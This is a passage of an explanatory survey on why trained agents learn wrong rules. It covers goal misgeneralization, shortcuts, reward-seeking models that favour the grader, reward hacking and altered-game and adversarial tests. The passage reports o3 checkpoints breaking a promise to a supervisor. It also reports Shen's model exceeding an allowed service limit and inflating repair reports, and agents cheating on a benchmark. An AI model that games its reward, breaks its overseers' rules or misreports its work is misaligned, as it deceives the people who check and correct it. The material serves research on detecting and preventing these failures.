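The proof resembles the one about the door. The observer mixes two changes in varying proportions and notes the proportion at which the agent's decision flips. Each flip gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the network may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal network is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

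One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge risks well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

The 2024 theorem applied only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses. That excludes nearly all reinforcement learning. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

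Coping with changes to the environment takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a machine's warning light always comes on when its engine overheats. An agent can predict both events, and achieve any goal that involves them, without learning which causes the other. If someone then disconnects the light, the agent's predictions go wrong. Richens and colleagues make the general point that transition probabilities usually don't determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An agent could therefore pass every test of new goals in one environment and still rely on a cue that fails in another.

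### Replies and extensions from 2026

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof combines a huge number of possible sequences. The version for random policies needs a failure rate below 50%, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best chance of success, even though its choices would reveal nothing.

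His paper also makes the result look less impressive. The theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is, because the goals in the proof set no time limit. After the first step, the agent can pursue them by moving at random until it happens to reach the door often enough. The only skill it needs is judging, at the start, which alternative is more likely. It can even achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has done so. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The theorem does fail in some cases where the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true state.

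Achieving these goals is therefore very different from what people usually mean by general ability. An agent could be good at a wide range of ordinary tasks but bad at estimating whether a door will open more than 300 times in 1,000 pushes. We could then conclude little about that agent from the theorem. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural, which is partly why they studied ordinary rewards.

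Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. For example, two mazes might share a junction where the way out is left in one and right in the other. An agent that does well in both must reach the junction with something different in its memory in each maze, since otherwise it would make the same choice in both.

Their theorem quantifies the difference. Suppose that a wrong turn loses one point, the agent always reaches the junction at step 10, γ is 0.99, and the agent's return in each maze is within 0.1 of the best possible. Then someone who could read the agent's memory at the junction could tell the mazes apart at least 89% of the time. This is useful for an internal diagnostic because it establishes in advance that the memory must contain certain information. But the theorem covers only differences that require different actions.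 The agent doesn't need to remember a difference between the mazes that doesn't affect the best route. Recovering the environment's transition probabilities from memory requires a further assumption, that the memory holds enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional test goals.

### Why the goal remains open

These theorems all take the agent's goal as given, so none of them identifies what the agent is trying to achieve. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. They also cite an earlier finding that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by seeing it act optimally in several environments.

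A good world model also does not make it more likely that the agent has learned the intended goal. As Richens and colleagues note, an agent can use an accurate model to pursue any well-defined objective. If training has produced a proxy goal, a better model will help the agent pursue it. Their result also concerns only what information the policy contains, not whether the agent uses that information to plan.

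Testing an agent in more situations narrows down its rule. Suppose the 100-square grid has a prize in one corner, and the agent loses a point for every step and starts in a random square each time. Every square now affects its average return, so to earn the highest return it must take a shortest route from wherever it starts. Ignoring the move in the prize square, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ policies still do this, but they differ only in which of the equally short routes they take.

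Yet "go to the prize" and "go to that corner" both fit these results perfectly, because the full state includes the prize's position and every state with the prize elsewhere still has N(s) = 0. The same ambiguity arises in the platform game CoinRun. The coin was at the end of every training level, so an agent heading for the coin earned the same reward as one heading for the end of the level.

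## Kinds of wrong rule that still score well

An agent that heads for the end of every CoinRun level collects every coin if the coin is always there. We need some standard other than its training score to call its rule wrong.

### What makes a rule wrong

A rule counts as wrong if it doesn't do what the designer intended in the situations that matter. A sceptic could object that any rule that scores well is right, because the reward is the only description of the task that the training program receives. On this view, an agent that collects as much reward as possible has learned the task, and a designer who wanted something else should have chosen a different reward.

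This objection is fair for an agent that will only meet situations like those in training, as long as the reward captures what the designer wants. If every future level has its coin at the right-hand end, running right is a good way to collect coins. The objection fails when the agent also has to act in other situations. A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points wherever it is, so an agent that runs past one does badly on the same reward that trained it.

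In some new situations, the reward does not determine which choice is right. Suppose an agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line, and now has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Only the designer can say whether the goal was the colour or the shape. The reward may also fail to capture what the designer wants, in which case a rule can be wrong even in situations the agent met thousands of times in training.

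Wrong rules come about in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. It helps to separate five kinds:

| Kind of wrong rule | What the agent does | Is the reward at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised routine | Repeats actions that worked before, whatever the screen shows | No |
| Shortcut | Responds to a cue that went with the right action in training | Not necessarily |
| Proxy goal | Pursues an outcome that coincided with reward in training | Not necessarily |
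| Seeking the score | Works out what the grader rewards and does that | Not necessarily |
| Exploiting a flawed reward | Earns reward in a way the designer did not want | Yes |

An agent can combine several of these wrong rules. For example, an agent that seeks a high score is likely to exploit any flaw it finds in the reward.

### A memorised routine

The Brute is a search program designed to exploit the lack of randomness in the original Atari games. It plays a game many times, records how many points followed each sequence of actions, and mostly replays the best sequence so far with variations. It doesn't need to interpret the screen, yet on some games its scores rivalled those of agents that had learned to respond to it.

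One early remedy was to begin each game with a random number of idle frames, up to 30. That produces only about 30 different openings, so an agent could memorise a routine for each. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) recommended randomly repeating the agent's previous action, which is now standard in Pong.

Suppose a routine switches actions 20 times, and the probability of a repetition is 0.25. The routine plays out as planned only if no repetition falls on a switch, which has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In nearly every game, then, some move comes late. The paddle ends up slightly out of place, and the remaining actions no longer fit what is on the screen. A fixed sequence can't correct for this the way an agent that tracks the ball can. When Machado and colleagues turned repetition on, the Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's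 held up much better.

Randomly repeating an agent's actions disturbs the timing of play but doesn't change the game's appearance or rules. An agent that responds to the wrong thing on the screen can still recover from a late move, so random repetition would not expose, for instance, a Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### A shortcut

That Pong agent relies on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted such cues in the training questions of a seven-billion-parameter language model. The model could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. Its training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually benefit from Python.

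In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question and none to the maths problems. One cue was a tag that resembled a reference number from a web index. The tag did not affect whether a question needed a search, but during training it appeared only on questions where searching tended to help. When the model searched and then answered correctly, the update reinforced the search, whether the question or the tag had prompted it.

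The researchers tested the model on maths problems with and without the tag. On a set of school-level problems, the trained model searched the web 40.1% of the time when the tag was present and 0.9% of the time when it was absent. Before training, it had almost never searched in either case. The trained model's accuracy was similar with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), because it could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. An evaluator who checked only the answers would therefore have seen almost no sign of the extra searches.

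Another cue was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. On the same school-level problems, it raised the search rate from zero to 9.5%, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. Even if every search had made a correct answer wrong, that would explain only 9.5 of the 11.8 points lost, so the cue probably disrupted the model in some other way too.

The shortcut also depended on how reliably the cue went with searching. Yang and colleagues varied what share of the examples with the answer-marker instruction were search questions, then measured how much the instruction increased searching on a harder set of maths problems. The increase was 21.7 points at 100%, about 12 at 90% and 80%, zero at 70%, and about 2 or less at 60% and 50%. The effect largely disappeared between 80% and 70%, but that threshold comes from a single cue and one training run at each level, so it may not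 hold for other cues or longer training.

Training with Python-like cues on the maths problems had little effect. When the researchers later put these cues on factual questions, the model ran hardly any more code than a model trained without them. They attribute the difference to competence, arguing that an agent can learn to associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

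The cue's meaning mattered too. When the Python-like cues were attached to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, unnecessary searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. The argument about competence rests on one tool that the model learned to use and one that it did not, and the two may differ in other relevant ways. If the argument is right, a rising accuracy curve does not rule out shortcuts, because shortcuts form on the tasks where accuracy improves.

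Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. For each tool call, a second language model judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without that tool. The agent lost 0.5 points for every call judged unnecessary and earned 1 point for a correct answer. After training with this penalty, it searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems that contained a cue, and it was about as accurate as an agent trained without any cues. They report this result only for maths problems, so it doesn't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

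### A proxy goal

An agent with a proxy goal can pursue the wrong outcome skilfully and flexibly. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who adopted the term from Shah and colleagues, provided the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

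In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The researchers trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin and continued to the end.

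An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agents touched it more often than this, so the coin had some influence on them.

Randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and randomising it in more levels helped further. An agent that completed every ordinary level but missed every coin in that 2% would still average 9.8 points out of a possible 10. A difference this small would be hard to see on a return curve, but it was enough to change what the agents learned, because the two rules earned different rewards only in those levels.

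The researchers found other proxy goals in maze games:

- **Cheese in a maze.** The agent played a mouse, and in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. Larger regions led to better results, but the agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.
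- **A line and a gem.** The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem (89% of the time), so it had learned more about the colour than the shape.
- **Keys and chests.** Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

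The cheese maze suggests that a few unusual levels will not always be enough. As long as the cheese stays near the corner, going to the corner is still a fairly good way to find it, so an agent that follows this proxy loses little reward.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features of the image, or because the agent achieves it more often. For instance, the agent collects keys before it opens chests, and keys give it more frequent signs of progress.

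An agent that fails in a new situation may be pursuing a proxy goal, or it may simply be lost. One way to tell the difference, demonstrated in a small grid, is to compare two explanations of the agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following an arbitrary rule that assigned a move to each square. When the goal moved and the agent went to its old position, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal. When the agent had memorised a route and got stuck after its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The method has to consider every goal the agent might have, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

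The CoinRun agent's critic had also learned to predict reward at the end wall, while its actor had learned to move right. The critic's forecasts of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

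A researcher who used the critic's forecasts as an internal diagnostic would have correctly concluded that the coin didn't affect them, but would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. In training, the coin ended each episode at the wall, so the agent had no experience of what lay beyond it, and nothing corrected the mismatch between the critic's forecasts and the agent's behavior.

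### Seeking the score itself

A language model can learn about the process that assigns its reward, which has no counterpart in CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define a reward-seeking model as one that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward. In one of their examples, the user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4.

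As long as the grader rewards what the designer wants, a model that seeks reward and a model that tries to do what the designer wants can behave identically and earn the same return. In CoinRun, training on more varied levels helped because the proxy goal sometimes led the agent away from the reward. But a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences loses no reward, however varied the training tasks are.

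To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks, all written as if a certain claim were true. If they had described the grader's preferences in the prompt instead, the model might not have believed the description or might have recognised it as a test.

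One test used two equivalent ways to build a list in Python, a compact expression called a comprehension and a longer loop. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.
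4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The documents must give users the opposite preference because, in earlier trials, models inferred one party's wishes from another's. A model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might conclude that users liked them too, and write them to please users.

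The researchers first checked the method on models whose training goals they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

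The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), then applies the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, although the trend's strength varied from test to test. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

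The most striking result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without it. Højmark and colleagues report how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | After documents in which the grader rewards completing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
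|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone.

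These results cover one training run and a narrow range of mostly coding tasks, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a single course project on a different model, so it does little to undermine the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

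Researchers have begun to study why it might do so. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. A trait can be any feature of the model's responses, such as reasoning about the grader.

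A trait can spread during training even if the reward does not depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where reward depends only on the hidden quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. In training, reward replaces reproductive success.

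DeepSeek's method of comparing answers within a group could reinforce reasoning about the grader, even if the reward only checks the final answer. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question include such reasoning, and 60% of those answers are right, compared with 40% of the others. Half of all the answers are then right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The answers that include reasoning about the grader have an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the others average −0.2, so training makes this reasoning more common.

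More diverse training may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a toy mathematical model. A trick that works in only one of 100 environments is reinforced in only 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough.

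If this is right, designers face a trade-off, because varied training discourages an agent from running past the coin but may encourage a more capable model to seek reward for its own sake. The second effect is much less well established than the first.

### A flawed reward

In CoinRun, the reward correctly expressed what the researchers wanted, but the agents learned the wrong rule from it. A reward can also favour behaviour that the designer doesn't want. Clark and Amodei (2016) gave the best-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, an article for OpenAI. Their agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored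 about 20% higher on average than human players.

Moving the coin in CoinRun lowers an agent's return, which reveals the problem. But the boat earns a high return by circling instead of finishing the race, so measuring its return more carefully would not reveal the fault. An evaluator needs a measure other than the reward, such as whether the boat finishes.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, states formally when a task creates this kind of conflict. Let V be the reward for one complete attempt at the task, minus a fixed baseline that represents acceptable work. Some of the possible attempts respect the rules that the agent has received, such as a limit on its use of a paid service, and others break them. A task contains a conflict if it meets two conditions:

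1. At least one attempt achieves the basic goal within the rules, with V ≥ 0.
2. max V (within the rules) < max V (breaking the rules).

The first condition ensures that an agent can complete the task while obeying the rules. The second means that the best rule-breaking attempt earns more reward than any attempt that obeys them. A researcher can prove the second condition for a given task by calculating an upper limit on the reward an agent can earn while obeying the rules and producing one rule-breaking attempt that exceeds it, without having to find the best one.

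In Shen's first example, the agent has to complete computing jobs using its own machine and a limited number of calls to an outside service. The reward accurately measures the work done but ignores the limit. Shen trained a language model with four billion weights on tasks like this. Under a strict limit, the fraction of the work it completed rose during training from 0.675 to 0.908. The share of attempts that broke the rules and earned more than was possible within them rose from 12.5% to 70.8%.

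The work in that example was real, so an independent check of the output would have shown only improvement. The excessive calls to the outside service would have appeared only in a record of how the agent did its work. In another example, the model had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, and its reward came from the published reports. Its reported score approached the maximum while it did less actual repair. Checking the software would have revealed this.

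A model can learn to break the rules even when most of its training tasks contain no conflict. After the same amount of training on the outside-service task, the model broke the rules 18.8% of the time when 25% of tasks contained a conflict and 81.3% of the time when all of them did. With more training on the 25% mixture, the rate rose to 97.9%.

In Shen's conflict tasks, the agent earned more reward by ignoring the limit than by respecting it. In the other tasks, it had permission to use more of the service, so both rules could earn the same reward. The minority of tasks where the rules differed therefore taught the agent the wrong rule. A minority of cases also made the difference in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels taught the agent the right rule.

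Shen also trained the model with a penalty of 1 for any attempt that broke a rule at any point. In principle, a penalty works if it is larger than the difference between the highest reward available by breaking the rules and the highest available by obeying them. If the best rule-breaking attempt earns 1.0 and the best obedient attempt earns 0.7, any penalty above 0.3 makes the obedient attempt earn more. In the outside-service tasks with a strict limit, the model trained with the penalty broke a rule in 8.3% of its 48 test attempts, but never for a profit. It completed 0.689 of the work, only slightly more than before training, so most of the apparent gain from training without the penalty had depended on exceeding the limit.

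The penalty was less effective on a model that had already learned to break the rules. Further training reduced the violations but didn't eliminate them. The penalty is also harder to use outside specially constructed tasks, because the designer must know which rules the reward leaves out and have a program that can check them.

By late 2026, the leading language models exploited flawed rewards much less often than some of their competitors, at least on one benchmark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the AI security company Gray Swan, which gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers, including Nvidia and Moonshot, cheated at least 10% of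 the time. Gray Swan argues that even a low rate matters because agents have many opportunities to cheat in an ordinary workday. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

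## Measuring return in altered environments

Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent trained on CoinRun had learned the wrong rule when they moved the coin, and they did not need to inspect its network. Someone sceptical of internal diagnostics can generalise this method by measuring return in altered versions of a game. If an alteration brings the agent into new states, return will depend on decisions that did not affect the original score.

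### Reading the opponent's paddle

The computer opponent in Atari's Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the paddle follows the ball. They had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, so the paddle's height accounts for about 99% of the variation in the ball's height.

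An agent can therefore take a shortcut and return the ball by lining its own paddle up with its opponent's. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

They came across the shortcut in an agent that they had designed to be readable. SCoBots, short for "successive concept bottleneck agents", choose each move in three steps:

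1. An object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions, previous positions, sizes and colours. In most of these experiments, a tool called OCAtari supplied the list from the game's memory.
2. A set of formulas, which people choose in advance, calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. An action selector picks a move from these numbers. It starts as a small neural network trained with PPO, and a program then converts it into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on named quantities.

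A person can follow the tree from the objects on the screen to the agent's move. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent turned right because its horizontal distance from the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball, so the researchers looked more closely at the opponent and noticed that it was following the ball.

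The researchers then tested this suspicion by running agents trained on standard Pong, without further training, in two altered versions of the game. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is. In NoEnemy, both SCoBots and ordinary networks fell to the level of random play, and several DQN agents did about as badly. Scores also fell in LazyEnemy.

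To correct the fault, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which could play both standard Pong and NoEnemy. In standard Pong, these agents averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBots that could see the opponent and 16.4 for the ordinary networks. The 0.3-point gap between the two kinds of SCoBot is much smaller than the variation in either kind's results. Standard scores therefore did not reveal which agents used the opponent's paddle, but hiding the paddle did.

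A second correction left the opponent in view and gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

This case supports both sides of the argument about diagnostics. Measuring return in the altered games confirmed the shortcut, even in ordinary networks that nobody could interpret. But the researchers thought of hiding the paddle only after reading a decision tree. They describe the problem as previously unknown, although Pong had been a standard test for more than ten years. Heat maps of the ordinary networks had not revealed it, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

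The readable agent also can't suggest every shortcut that an ordinary network might use. People must supply the relations it can use, and the researchers note that a list of objects leaves out the maze in a game like Ms. Pac-Man. The ordinary networks happened to share the shortcut found in the tree, but a network that works from pixels could also use cues that never appear in the list.

### Why test agents on easier games

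*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to many games with HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. Earlier tests had moved agents to harder versions of their games, and scores fell. A person's score might also fall in a harder game, so the drop did not show that the agent had learned a wrong rule. Most HackAtari alterations make a game easier. If the cars in a road-crossing game stop moving, for example, and the agent then crosses less often, added difficulty cannot be the reason.

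The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so the researchers could not rewrite the rules. HackAtari instead overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. To create LazyEnemy, the researchers found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever this value is positive, meaning that the ball is heading for the agent, the program replaces the opponent's height with its previous height, so the opponent's paddle stays where it is. The overwriting takes almost no time, and the altered games run as fast as the originals.

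The first version, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games. A year later there were more than 200, including these:

- **Freeway.** The player guides a chicken across a busy road. In the altered game, all the cars have stopped.
- **Frostbite.** The player jumps between drifting blocks of ice. The altered blocks line up and keep still.
- **Kangaroo.** A mother kangaroo climbs to her joey past monkeys that punch her and throw coconuts. The altered game has no dangerous monkeys or coconuts.
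- **Space Invaders.** The protective shields move one or three pixels to the right, a change that people often fail to notice.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested PPO, DQN, two successors to DQN, IMPALA (a method that trains a more complex network on many copies of the game at once) and several agents that work from lists of objects, including SCoBots. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The tests covered 17 games with one to four variations each. The paper gives the total number of variations as 32 in one place and 30 in another.

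Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the altered games overall. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games, but its average on the altered games was still above an expert human's because its original scores were so high. For example, an agent that drops from ten times the human level to three times has lost 70% of its score but is still superhuman. A researcher who looked only at the average for the altered games would miss the loss.

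### The comparison with people

The argument from easier games works only if the altered games are no harder than the originals. To check this, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the results of 128, though one passage in the paper gives 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. The comparison covered 15 games. Unlike the agents, people largely maintained their scores in the altered versions.

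The agents had far more practice than the people did, since 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play at Atari's 60 frames a second. But people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A person might start with a poor rule for the new version and replace it within a minute. The comparison therefore supports the claim the argument depends on, that the altered games are not harder. It is weaker evidence that people had learned the right rule in the original game and the agents had not.

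The choice of games also limits what the human comparison shows, because the researchers selected variations on which most agents had done badly. IMPALA's losses on 10 of 15 games show how badly a strong agent can fail at something people find easy, but they do not measure how often an arbitrary small change would cause such a failure.

In some variations, the score can also fall for a reason unrelated to adapting. Players of Kangaroo earn points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor punching them because this earns more points than rescuing the joey. If the monkeys were removed, the agent would lose those points. Its score would then show that it had not been heading for the joey, but the original fault was in the reward. The researchers found this fault in the standard game by counting completed levels, which ignores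 the points for punching. Return alone could miss the fault in any altered game where the exploit still works, as with the circling boat in CoastRunners.

### What a drop in score shows

An easier version of a game can still be unfamiliar to the agent. An agent trained only on moving traffic has never encountered a screen full of parked cars, and its network may respond erratically to any input unlike those in training. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results fit that explanation, but many also fit a less specific one, in which the agent uses sensible cues but its network misidentifies them on an unfamiliar screen.

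An agent that fails to cross an empty road has a faulty decision rule there, whether the cause is a shortcut or general fragility. Someone who plans to use the agent on such roads doesn't need to know which it is, but a designer who wants to repair the agent does. Removing a shortcut requires breaking the link between the cue and the right action during training, while general fragility may call for training on a wider variety of screens.

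A rough calculation shows how much the second explanation can weaken the evidence. Suppose an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle has a 95% chance of failing when the paddle disappears, and an agent that tracks the ball has a 50% chance because the gap on the screen confuses its network. A failure would then make the shortcut 1.9 times as likely, relative to ball-tracking, as it was before the test. If the ball-tracking agent had only a 5% chance of failing, the same result would make the shortcut 19 times as likely.

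Testers can lower that second probability by choosing changes carefully. In LazyEnemy, the paddle looks the same and only its movement differs, so an agent that fails there is not reacting to a missing object. As a further control, testers could recolour the paddle but let it keep following the ball. An agent that copes with the new colour but fails when the paddle freezes probably depends on where the paddle is. In Pong, the decision tree is separate evidence for the same conclusion, at least for the SCoBots.

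The success of the corrected SCoBots in NoEnemy is less informative than it looks, because those agents have no opponent on their list of objects. They receive the same kind of information in both versions, so nothing about NoEnemy is unfamiliar to them. Their success does show that an agent can win without seeing its opponent, so NoEnemy is not simply too hard.

### Letting a program search for failures

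People thought of each of these alterations, and they can miss important ones. A program can do part of the searching. To look for weaknesses in a Pong agent, for example, it could take positions from recorded games, shift the ball or a paddle slightly, let the agent play on from there, and keep the changes that make the agent lose the most points. It would then vary those changes and repeat the test. This kind of search can find a rare failure much sooner than ordinary test games can, as long as positions where the agent does slightly worse tend to be close to positions where it fails.

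*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method of this general kind for agents that play with or against others. MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different failures instead of looking for the single worst one. It requires no training and does not depend on how the agent is built.

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment, so a tester can alter the environment by training an opponent solely to beat one particular agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program.

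Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

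The attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. A beginner would lose every game to the full program, so the attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

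They repeated the attack on the repaired program. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. With KataGo at 4,096 visits, this attacker won 95.7% of its games against the repaired program and 97.3% against the original. Even when the original KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

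This attacker loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so its wins suggest something odd about KataGo's rule rather than greater skill on the attacker's part. As with HackAtari's easier games, difficulty doesn't explain the failure. People can also exploit the weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

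KataGo's value estimate, an internal reading, gave almost no warning. For most of a typical lost game it put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. The researchers later found a trace of the fault inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity differed clearly in a few parts of the 26th layer. They knew which positions to compare because the attack had already produced them, whereas in Pong the inspection came first and suggested the test.

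### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. Five months later, the original attacker lost all 50 games against the new network, which used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

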